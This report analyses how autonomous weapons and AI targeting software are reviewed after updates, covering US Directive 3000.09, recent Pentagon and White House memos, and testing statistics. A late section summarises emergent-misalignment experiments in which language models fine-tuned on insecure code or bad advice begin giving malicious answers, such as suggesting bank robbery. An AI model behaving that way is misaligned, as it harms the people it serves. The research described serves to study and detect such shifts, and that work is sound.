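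In Gaza, the programs that have attracted the most attention are Lavender and Gospel, which propose targets to officers in headquarters. Israel reviews weapons, according to Buchan, but it has not described how. Outsiders therefore do not know whether its lawyers examined either program before use or after later changes.

Updates to such programs may be even harder to follow than updates to drones. Lavender's suggestions can change when its data change, without a new version of the program. If officers lowered the score at which it marks a person as a suspected fighter, the list of targets could double overnight without anyone retraining a model or buying a weapon. Under a procedure that begins with a purchase, no lawyer would be asked to review the change.

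## United States policy documents: review rules under pressure to move faster

The United States publishes its main rules on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can follow how officials change them to get weapons into use faster. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the Pentagon and the White House issued several documents with that aim. None openly abolishes the weapons review, and they mostly shorten or move other steps, such as purchasing and software authorisation. A rewrite of Directive 3000.09, which could change much more, was due by 3 September 2026 but doesn't seem to be public.

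### Which weapons need senior review

The Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group that advises on reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and considered the new text an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

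The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior review of many autonomous weapons. It does not prohibit such weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have said it does. Three officials must approve a weapon subject to this review before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, for a total of six approvals from four officials.

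At the first stage, the officials mostly examine the design and the plans for testing it. They check, for instance, that the weapon will break off an attack or ask its operator for more input if it can't finish within the intended time and area. A preliminary legal review must already be complete. At the second stage, they look for a completed legal review and results from tests under realistic conditions, including things an enemy might do to defeat the weapon.

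Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against equipment
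- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might include some jammers

These weapons still need a weapons review and testing. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. Decision-support software that proposes targets to a headquarters is probably not a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

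The hypothetical drone that searches a square of ground for self-propelled guns needs senior review because nobody selects the particular gun it attacks. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous even if the radio link fails on the way, unless its software may look for another vehicle after losing the first.

The exemption for "specific target groups" is harder to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the department has not explained how tightly bounded a group must be. The directive's glossary is stricter than the article suggests, since it excludes a general class of targets and even a particular model of tank. But the glossary doesn't resolve the article's best example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks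 have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether an operator still counts as having selected the targets.

Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users choose to keep them so. Just Security describes Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, as able to find and track targets but reportedly waiting for an operator to decide on each attack. An update could remove that step without new hardware. The directive covers this case by requiring commanders to get specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

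### What the directive requires after an update

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, putting it outside the scope of the earlier approval. This threshold is more detailed than most that states use for a new weapons review. The countermeasures criterion is relevant to a model that engineers have retrained because the enemy started hanging nets over its guns.

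As with the Army's weapons reviews, much depends on the wording of the original request. If the request listed nets, smoke and decoys as expected countermeasures, and the testers tried them, the retrained model may not need all six approvals again. This gives developers a good reason to ask for broad approval at the start, though they would have to do more testing to justify it.

A manufacturer that sent a new model every two weeks would need 156 approvals a year if every version fell outside the earlier scope. Probably nobody at the Pentagon expects four of its most senior officials to issue approvals at that rate. The directive sets no deadline for their decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

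The testing rules also cover smaller changes. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must be tested appropriately to make sure critical safety features have not got worse. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify any new "operating state", roughly a mode such as searching, tracking or returning to base. Each new state needs its own tests, as directed by the Pentagon's operational test office. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require an operational test of the whole system.

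This works well for an update that lets a drone go from "target lost" back to "searching", because engineers can see the new connection in the design. It works less well for a retrained targeting model, because the drone may have the same states as before but mistake three times as many tractors for guns. Testers would then have to rely on the general duty to protect critical safety features, which the directive does not define. A careful tester would count the ability to tell a tractor from a gun as one of these features, but a hurried one might check only that the abort button still works.

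The directive provides for frequent updates. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and the senior officials must verify before fielding that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't require anyone to show that retesting can be equally fast.

### Whether officials can waive the weapons review

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver can cover the six approvals and their conditions, including the condition that lawyers have finished their review. The military services must still obtain a legal review whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover requires it. The testing rules also stay in force.

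On this reading, an urgent waiver removes the senior review but not the weapons review. It could still weaken the weapons review in practice, because no senior official would have to confirm before fielding that the lawyers had finished. The clause also sets no expiry date for a waiver.

Congress seems to have thought that the Pentagon might waive legal reviews too, since its latest reporting law requires a list of autonomous weapons that have received such a waiver. Lawmakers may simply have been thorough, or the department may believe it has this power under some other rule. Either way, the department could remove the duty to conduct legal reviews by issuing a new directive. Since the defence authorisation act for 2024, the secretary has had to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research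 Service. The committees can object, but the law doesn't give them a veto.

### From the 2025 drone memo to the presidential memorandum

On 10 July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo called *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. It withdrew earlier restrictions on small drones, classed them as consumable supplies, and let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them. It did not amend Directive 3000.09, so a colonel who wanted an autonomous attack drone still needed the senior review and the weapons review. But more buyers will probably want more kinds of drone, and the memo did not speed up the lawyers' reviews.

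On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, inferred from the order that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow its AI model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in one. A supplier's refusal can stop a weapon that reviewers might have approved, although it is not a form of review, and the January order was meant to end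 such refusals.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence use of AI. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive after that. In the memorandum, Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also told them to test AI systems rigorously and gave them 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

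One clause that bears directly on updates requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute with Anthropic had made officials fear that companies might switch off or restrict their products, and the clause seems to be aimed at that risk. But it would also stop a drone maker from quietly sending a retrained model to units. Officials would at least learn that a new version existed, which is the first thing a reviewer needs to know. The memorandum doesn't define a material modification, so the argument over thresholds would probably start again in contract negotiations.

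The American privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, saw more continuity than change. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he called an update of the directive sensible given the pace of technology, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. His assessment seems fair, since the memorandum orders both faster adoption and rigorous testing without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

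The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of 13 August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still gave the directive's date as 25 January 2023. A few web searches found no later announcement of a new version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it. The 2023 text was public from the start, so keeping its replacement secret would be a marked change. Until a new text appears, nobody outside government can tell whether the rewrite keeps the six approvals, the separate legal duty or the retesting rules.

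### Software rules and the counter-drone memo

An instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages developers to use AI to write code but treats that code as "unverified input". The code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand, and a human must approve any AI-written change to a function critical to safety or security.

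The instruction therefore keeps the existing checks and adds some. Development teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. For a targeting program, that record could help a lawyer see what has changed since the last review. The likely problem is the number of changes AI can write, because a person must still approve every safety-critical one.

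Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated 28 September, is less favourable to review. It covers weapons and equipment for stopping hostile or unauthorised drones, which have been flying over American bases. Many of these weapons are exempt from senior review because they defend a base against equipment rather than people. For those weapons, the weapons review and the safety review are therefore among the main checks left.

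In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reported that the memo requires reviewers to treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. The memo also orders a single approval process to cut software authorisation on military networks from months to days or weeks. This process applies only to systems that have already been tested and validated, so it should shorten the wait after testing but not the testing itself. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews. That looks like a good way to save time, since two services assessing the same jammer could start from the same evidence.

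Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) says that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The earlier copy sent completed legal reviews to a deputy general counsel responsible for drone programmes. The corrected copy sends them to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

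This moves a legal review only after a lawyer has completed it, so it should not affect the lawyer's finding. But it puts an adviser from the organisation that wants quick fielding between the reviewing lawyer and the general counsel. The change is harmless if the adviser only collects and forwards opinions, and could even help lawyers reuse earlier work, but it matters much more if the adviser can send an unwelcome opinion back for revision. Vincent's report doesn't make clear which role the adviser has.

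The corrected copy also omits a sentence committing the deputy general counsel to help coordinate a "fielding review". According to a footnote, the correction removes references to that post, so officials may have deleted the sentence for that reason alone. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review regardless of this deletion.

The new records could distort decisions because they count only one kind of mistake. Suppose 20 hostile drones a month approach a base, the current defensive software stops 12 of them, and a new version would stop 16. During a two-week review, about two drones get through that the new version would have stopped, and officials record those as a risk of inaction. If reviewers find that the new version sometimes mistakes medical helicopters for drones, they may prevent a disaster, but Vincent mentions no matching record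 of harm avoided. The records could also group refusals on legal grounds with clerical oversights such as an unsigned form.

However, if the task force published totals from the records, they could finally show how long approvals take and which office causes the delay. The task force has so far given no sign that it plans to do so.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is also changing who manages drones. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described its purpose as bringing the military's drone operations together. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that it was meant to address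 a purchasing system that could not keep pace with technology.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that set the timetable for the command. Officials are to discuss the command's purchasing and "service-like" powers with Congress by 31 December, and the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

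The published details of the plan do not mention weapons review, but a command that buys its own weapons would need someone to review them. Directive 3000.09 gives that duty to the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies. The new command could join that list or rely on the services' lawyers. A single legal office for drones might build expertise in trained models and spare manufacturers from seeking separate opinions from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. But it would work for the commander whose main job was to field drones quickly, and no other service would be likely to catch its mistakes.

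The table shows how each document affects the checks on a weapon. "Left alone" means the document does not directly change the check.

| Document | Weapons review | Senior review | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone memo, July 2025 | Left alone | Left alone | Moves purchasing and some testing to lower-ranking commanders |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Left alone | Orders a rewrite, contents unknown | Adds testing methods and approval of suppliers' material changes |
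| Software instruction, September 2026 | Left alone | Left alone | Keeps code checks and adds human approval |
| Counter-drone memo, September 2026, corrected in November | Moves completed reviews through the task force | Left alone | Shortens software authorisation |
| Plan for the new command, November 2026 | Could move to the command | Left alone | Could move purchasing to the command |

### The case that delay costs lives

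The official argument for speed is that troops die while they wait for equipment. Under Department of Defense policy on urgent needs, the department's highest priority is to give forces in conflict what they need to overcome unforeseen threats and reduce the risk of casualties. Hegseth wrote in the counter-drone memo that "protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions." The presidential memorandum adds that competitors are deploying autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight.

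This argument is convincing for a jammer that protects a barracks. Delay endangers identifiable people, the jammer is unlikely to kill a bystander, and a commander can usually turn it off. The argument is weaker for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, because the people most at risk from a bad update are civilians who had no part in the decision. As far as the public accounts show, neither memorandum gives a figure for casualties caused by slow review.

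Critics worry that people are already struggling to check what AI systems produce. At a hearing in Washington in September, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning concerns checks during an operation, but the same problem arises earlier if reviewers have only days to assess a new model. The critics don't have figures for lives saved by review either. Both sides would have a better case if the Pentagon measured how long a version waits for a decision and how long testers and lawyers spend working on it. If most of the time is spent waiting, officials could shorten reviews a great deal without giving up any evidence.

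### Cuts and dismissals in the reviewing offices

While these documents called for faster decisions, the department cut the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He considered some of the office's work redundant. The Pentagon's next budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

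The services run most tests, so testing will continue despite the cuts. But Directive 3000.09 requires this office to set standards for testing changes made after a weapon's initial operational test, and to decide how much extra testing a new operating state needs. With half the staff and many more updates, the office will probably have to leave more of those decisions to the services that want the weapons. The presidential memorandum's call for standard testing methods would help only if enough people remained to apply them.

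Hegseth also dismissed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and sought a new one for the Navy, saying that the military's lawyers should not be roadblocks. The Army's senior lawyer leads the office that conducts the Army's weapons reviews. Replacing that lawyer does not reduce the number of reviewers, but it could make a junior lawyer hesitate to reject a weapon that the secretary wants. No public evidence shows that any review came out differently as a result, but the review records are classified, so outsiders would be unlikely to know if one had.

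### The rules a Senate panel approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence authorisation act for 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and add testing criteria. Liang notes that the committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Under the draft, an operator must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records may be the most useful part of the draft for frequent updates, since testers could use them to compare what two versions did in similar situations. The test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut would be responsible for ensuring that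 the weapons work as expected.

The text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. A statute would prevent a defense secretary from abolishing the senior review by memo. It would also make the process harder to adjust if four senior officials could not handle the number of updates.

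The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would only require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 November the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass a law creating one, which suggests the draft had not yet become law.

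## Calculations and experiments: how much testing an update needs

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a targeting model mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, testers need at least 2,995 trials without a mistake. An army that updated the model every week and restarted the count each time would need about 156,000 trials a year. Recorded footage, simulation and earlier results can replace some of those trials. The number depends on how much an update changes the model. In experiments, even routine retraining has changed which objects a model gets wrong.

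### How many trials a version needs

Suppose a model has the same chance p of making a certain mistake in every trial. Its chance of completing n trials without the mistake is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly want a model that bad to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through by luck, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

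A targeting model probably makes mistakes far more often than a car kills someone, so weapons testers can work with larger rates and fewer trials. The table gives the numbers for 95 per cent confidence. The last column assumes a test range that can run 50 trials a day.

| Mistake rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails | Days on the range if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
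| 5% | 59 | 93 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 600 |

The row that applies depends on where the army will use the weapon. Completing 299 trials without a mistake might be enough for empty farmland but not for a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, where a 1 per cent mistake rate would mean about 20 false matches. Boulanin similarly thinks states can only set the acceptable rate case by case.

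Good models can fail this kind of test. One with a true mistake rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent limit, would make at least one mistake in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow for this by running more trials, as the third column shows, but that takes longer.

A bad model can also pass by chance. One that makes the mistake in exactly 1 per cent of trials has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If its manufacturer submitted it 14 times with trivial changes, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. A company that releases a new version every week makes that many attempts in about three months, without any intention to cheat. Testers should therefore keep the results of failed versions and ask what the manufacturer changed between those and the version that passed.

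### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the mistake rate stays constant, the trials are independent, and the test conditions resemble those in which forces will use the weapon. Zhao, Robu and colleagues accept a constant rate as an approximation for cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), but they expect the approximation to fail when engineers change the trained parts of the system during testing. Testers therefore can't count 100 clean trials from each of three versions as 300 trials of the newest.

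Independent trials are hard to obtain. Suppose a drone makes ten flights over a range and passes 30 tractors on each. The tractors on one flight share the same light, weather and camera, so the 300 sightings may not be 300 independent trials. If the model always gets either all 30 right or all 30 wrong on a flight, the testers have only ten independent trials, and ten without a mistake can rule out only a mistake rate above 26 per cent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that a car's successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

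Salako and Muhammad also show that counting failures without recording their type can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate software's reliability, even when they try to be cautious. A drone's test report therefore needs separate counts of the guns the drone missed and the tractors it attacked.

An enemy can undermine all three assumptions at once. Suppose a model never recognises a gun under a net, and one gun in 500 had a net at the time of the tests. There would be a 55 per cent chance that none of the guns in 299 trials had a net, in which case the tests would not reveal the weakness. If the enemy then learned of it and covered every gun, the model would miss all of them, even though its software had not changed. Road testers don't have this problem, because conditions such as rain don't change to exploit a car's weaknesses.

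When a drone fails to recognize guns, the harm falls mainly on the army that owns it. The danger to civilians comes from the retraining that follows, as with the tanks covered in tires, because trials of the old version are weak evidence of what mistakes the new one will make.

The formula is still useful as a best case. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, conceded that it is normally wrong to assume nothing changes, but argued that the calculation shows how overoptimistic a claim is. If a manufacturer claims a mistake rate below 0.1 per cent after 200 trials, that is too few trials to support the claim even on the most generous assumptions.

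### Why more reviewers may not shorten the wait

Hiring more reviewers raises review capacity, but it may not reduce review delay. The figures in the next two examples are illustrative.

Suppose a manufacturer releases a new version every 7 days, and a team needs 30 days to review one. A single team could review about 12 of the 52 versions released each year. Five teams working in parallel could review them all, but by the time a team approved one version, the manufacturer would have released four newer ones. Troops would use the approved version for a week until the next approval, so their software would always be between 30 and 37 days old. Adding five more teams would not make it any newer, because the first five would already be reviewing every version.

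If the enemy changed its camouflage every two weeks, each approved version would be at least two camouflage changes out of date when it reached the front. The ministry could still truthfully report that it had reviewed every version and had no backlog.

A shorter review would reduce the delay and the number of teams needed. If a review took five days, one team could finish each version before the next arrived. Testing is the easiest part to speed up by adding resources. Ten ranges could complete 2,995 trials in six days, while one range would need 60. Adding lawyers would not speed up a legal opinion proportionally, but a lawyer could start reading results before testing finished.

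### What a quick screen would miss

An army could also use a quick screen to pick out material changes for full review and send the other updates straight to the troops. Suppose one update in ten is a material change and the screen catches 80 per cent of those. A model with 52 updates a year would have about five material changes, and about one of them would reach the troops unreviewed. An army with 30 such models would miss about 30 material changes a year.

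If the screen also wrongly flagged a tenth of the minor updates, reviewers would do about nine full reviews a year for each model instead of 52. One team could handle that even if each review took 30 days. Whether missing one change a year is acceptable depends on what the change does. Failing to notice that a model had become slightly worse at finding guns would be far less serious than failing to notice that it had started to attack ambulances.

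A missed change would probably stay in use for some time, since engineers usually build each version on the one before. On average, the next update that triggers a full review would come about six weeks later, and that review would take another 30 days. Reviewers who compared the new version only with its immediate predecessor might miss the change again. They should compare it with the last version that passed a full review, which would also help them notice small updates that add up to a large one.

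The 80 per cent is the hardest figure to establish. In this example the screen would pass about 43 updates a year, one of them material. An office that fully reviewed four of the 43 each year, chosen at random, would find the material one roughly once a decade. It could estimate the figure much faster by running the screen on versions to which engineers had deliberately added faults and counting how many it flagged, although real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

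### Experiments on narrow training of language models

A screen works only if someone can tell from a description of an update, or from a few quick tests, that the model's behaviour has changed. Experiments on language models suggest this can be difficult.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects.

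Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each set, gave them 44 test prompts, and used another model to judge whether the replies showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and people checking the training data are more likely to overlook them.

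Later experiments found high but varying rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Of the 1,344 replies each model gave to prompts outside its training subject, 26.8 per cent were misaligned for the medical model, 34.5 per cent for the financial model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, went from more than 95 per cent aligned answers to more than 40 per cent misaligned ones. The rate varied widely among the 44 questions, so a tester who tried only a few could easily have underestimated the problem.

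The effect does not always appear. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one showed a significant effect, with 18 per cent of its answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples, and found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code only when three quarters of the examples were bad.

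Tests may not detect the start of such a shift. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and found one associated with morally questionable characters. This feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the score on the 44 prompts was still zero. Small updates can also undo the damage. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned replies from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent. The number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to how much an update changes a model.

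### What carries over to targeting models

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, and a drone maker would not knowingly label tractors as guns. Hurried staff labelling footage from the front would make some mistakes, but probably in far fewer than a quarter of the labels.

The likely cause of the effect is also specific to language models. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that training on bad examples strengthens the unpleasant ones. A model that only draws boxes around vehicles has no such characters to imitate. Wood and Hamilton link their warning about small changes in training to a magazine article about an AI trained on "sloppy code". The article is weak support for a claim about drone cameras, but studies of image recognition provide better evidence.

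The more general lesson still applies. A model uses the same weights for many different inputs, so training it on new examples of one thing can change its response to another. The experiments are more directly relevant to decision-support software built on a language model, because bad training might change how it describes evidence or ranks targets, though none of the experiments tested this.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If something similar worked for targeting models, testers could use it to decide which objects to check first.

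### Image recognition after retraining

When engineers retrain an image classifier, the new version mislabels some pictures that the old one labelled correctly, which researchers call negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy but gave different answers on 10.4 per cent of the pictures.

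Yan and colleagues then examined the kinds of update engineers make in practice. The error rates in the table are the shares of all test pictures that each version got wrong, and the last column gives the share that the old version got right and the new version got wrong.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
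| Twice as many training pictures | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Categories raised from 500 to 1,000, tested on the original 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

In the first row, the model's answers went from right to wrong on about 64 of every 1,000 pictures and from wrong to right on about as many, so the error rate barely changed. The second update made the model better overall but introduced about 40 new mistakes per 1,000 pictures. The third resembles training a drone that attacks tanks to attack supply trucks as well. The model became worse on the original categories, partly because it now had twice as many labels to choose from.

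The percentages would probably be lower for a good targeting model, which has fewer categories to tell apart. The share of newly wrong pictures, or negative flips, also can't exceed the new version's total error rate, so a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time can have at most 1 per cent negative flips. But two versions with the same 1 per cent error rate could make different mistakes. A lawyer reviewing the update would want to know if the old version confused guns with wrecked tanks and the new one confuses guns with school buses.

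*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training on old and new data together still led to a high rate of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can also weaken a model's resistance to deliberate deception. Testers would therefore have to repeat any trials that used decoys or altered images.

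Engineers can reduce negative flips by rewarding the new model for agreeing with the old one, especially where the old one was right. With this method, Yan and colleagues cut the share in the first row from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. That trade-off looks worthwhile for a weapon. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports further reductions without a loss of accuracy. Testers still have to look for the negative flips that remain.

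Changing conditions also limit how far old test results apply. The U.S. Navy uses trained models on underwater drones to look for mines. A defence official quoted by the software company Latent AI said the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from that off Hawaii. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that new tools cut the time to update these models from six months to a few days. According to gCaptain, the Navy can now send a new model to a drone when it surfaces, without taking it out of the water.

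The 97 per cent figure measures how quickly the Navy can update a model, not how thoroughly anyone tests it. A cut of that size leaves about five and a half days. At 50 trials a day, a test range would complete about 275 in that time, slightly too few to rule out a mistake rate of 1 per cent.

### What automated tests and simulation can save

An automated regression test runs a stored set of cases on each new version and compares the results with the old version's. For a targeting model, the cases could be recorded pictures of guns, tractors and ambulances. A computer can process 3,000 pictures in minutes, whereas 2,995 live trials would occupy a test range for 60 days. The same formula applies if the pictures are independent and resemble what the drone will encounter. This is also the natural way to count negative flips, because both versions process the same pictures.

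Testing on stored pictures saves less when conditions change. Pictures taken before the enemy used nets cannot show how the new version handles nets, so someone has to add new pictures after each change in tactics. Engineers who see the stored pictures too often may also tune the model to them, so testers should keep some that the manufacturer never sees. Test flights are still needed to check whether the camera shakes, whether the video freezes and whether the drone lands where the software aimed.

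For ordinary software, testers can often skip tests that a change cannot affect. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) describes tools that record which files each test depends on and rerun only the tests that use a changed file. Such tools could save a lot of work after a repair to a drone's radio code, but they would save less after retraining, because every recognition test depends on the model's weights.

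Record-keeping can save time too. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the versions of everything that went into it, so that a computer can find the out-of-date items. A lawyer would then see at once that the accuracy figures came from an earlier model, instead of searching through files for hours. The labels would not reduce the number of trials needed.

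Tests can go out of date without anyone noticing. *AgentProofBench* (2026) measured this with automatic checkers that AI models had written to judge whether software agents had completed tasks on websites. When fully correct checkers were reused after a requirement changed, 83 of 89 from one model (93 per cent) and 80 of 83 from another (96 per cent) were still correct. Testing weapons is very different from checking tasks on websites, but even a failure rate of a few per cent would matter if nobody rechecked the tests.

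Simulation is most useful for rare events. If an ambulance parked beside a gun appears in one search in 1,000, then 300 realistic flights will probably not include one. Analysts can put one in half of 300 simulated runs, then give those runs less weight to match how often the situation really occurs. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulations, detailed data or a full statement of the assessor's prior beliefs. In war, the weights can also become wrong if the enemy starts parking guns beside ambulances more often.

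In 2015, Boulanin suggested lowering the cost of testing by using simulation and by letting manufacturers run tests to an agreed standard. Neither he nor Salako and Muhammad report a measured saving for a weapon. To measure it, an army would have to test the same updates in simulation and on a range, then count the serious faults the simulation missed.

### How far earlier evidence can count

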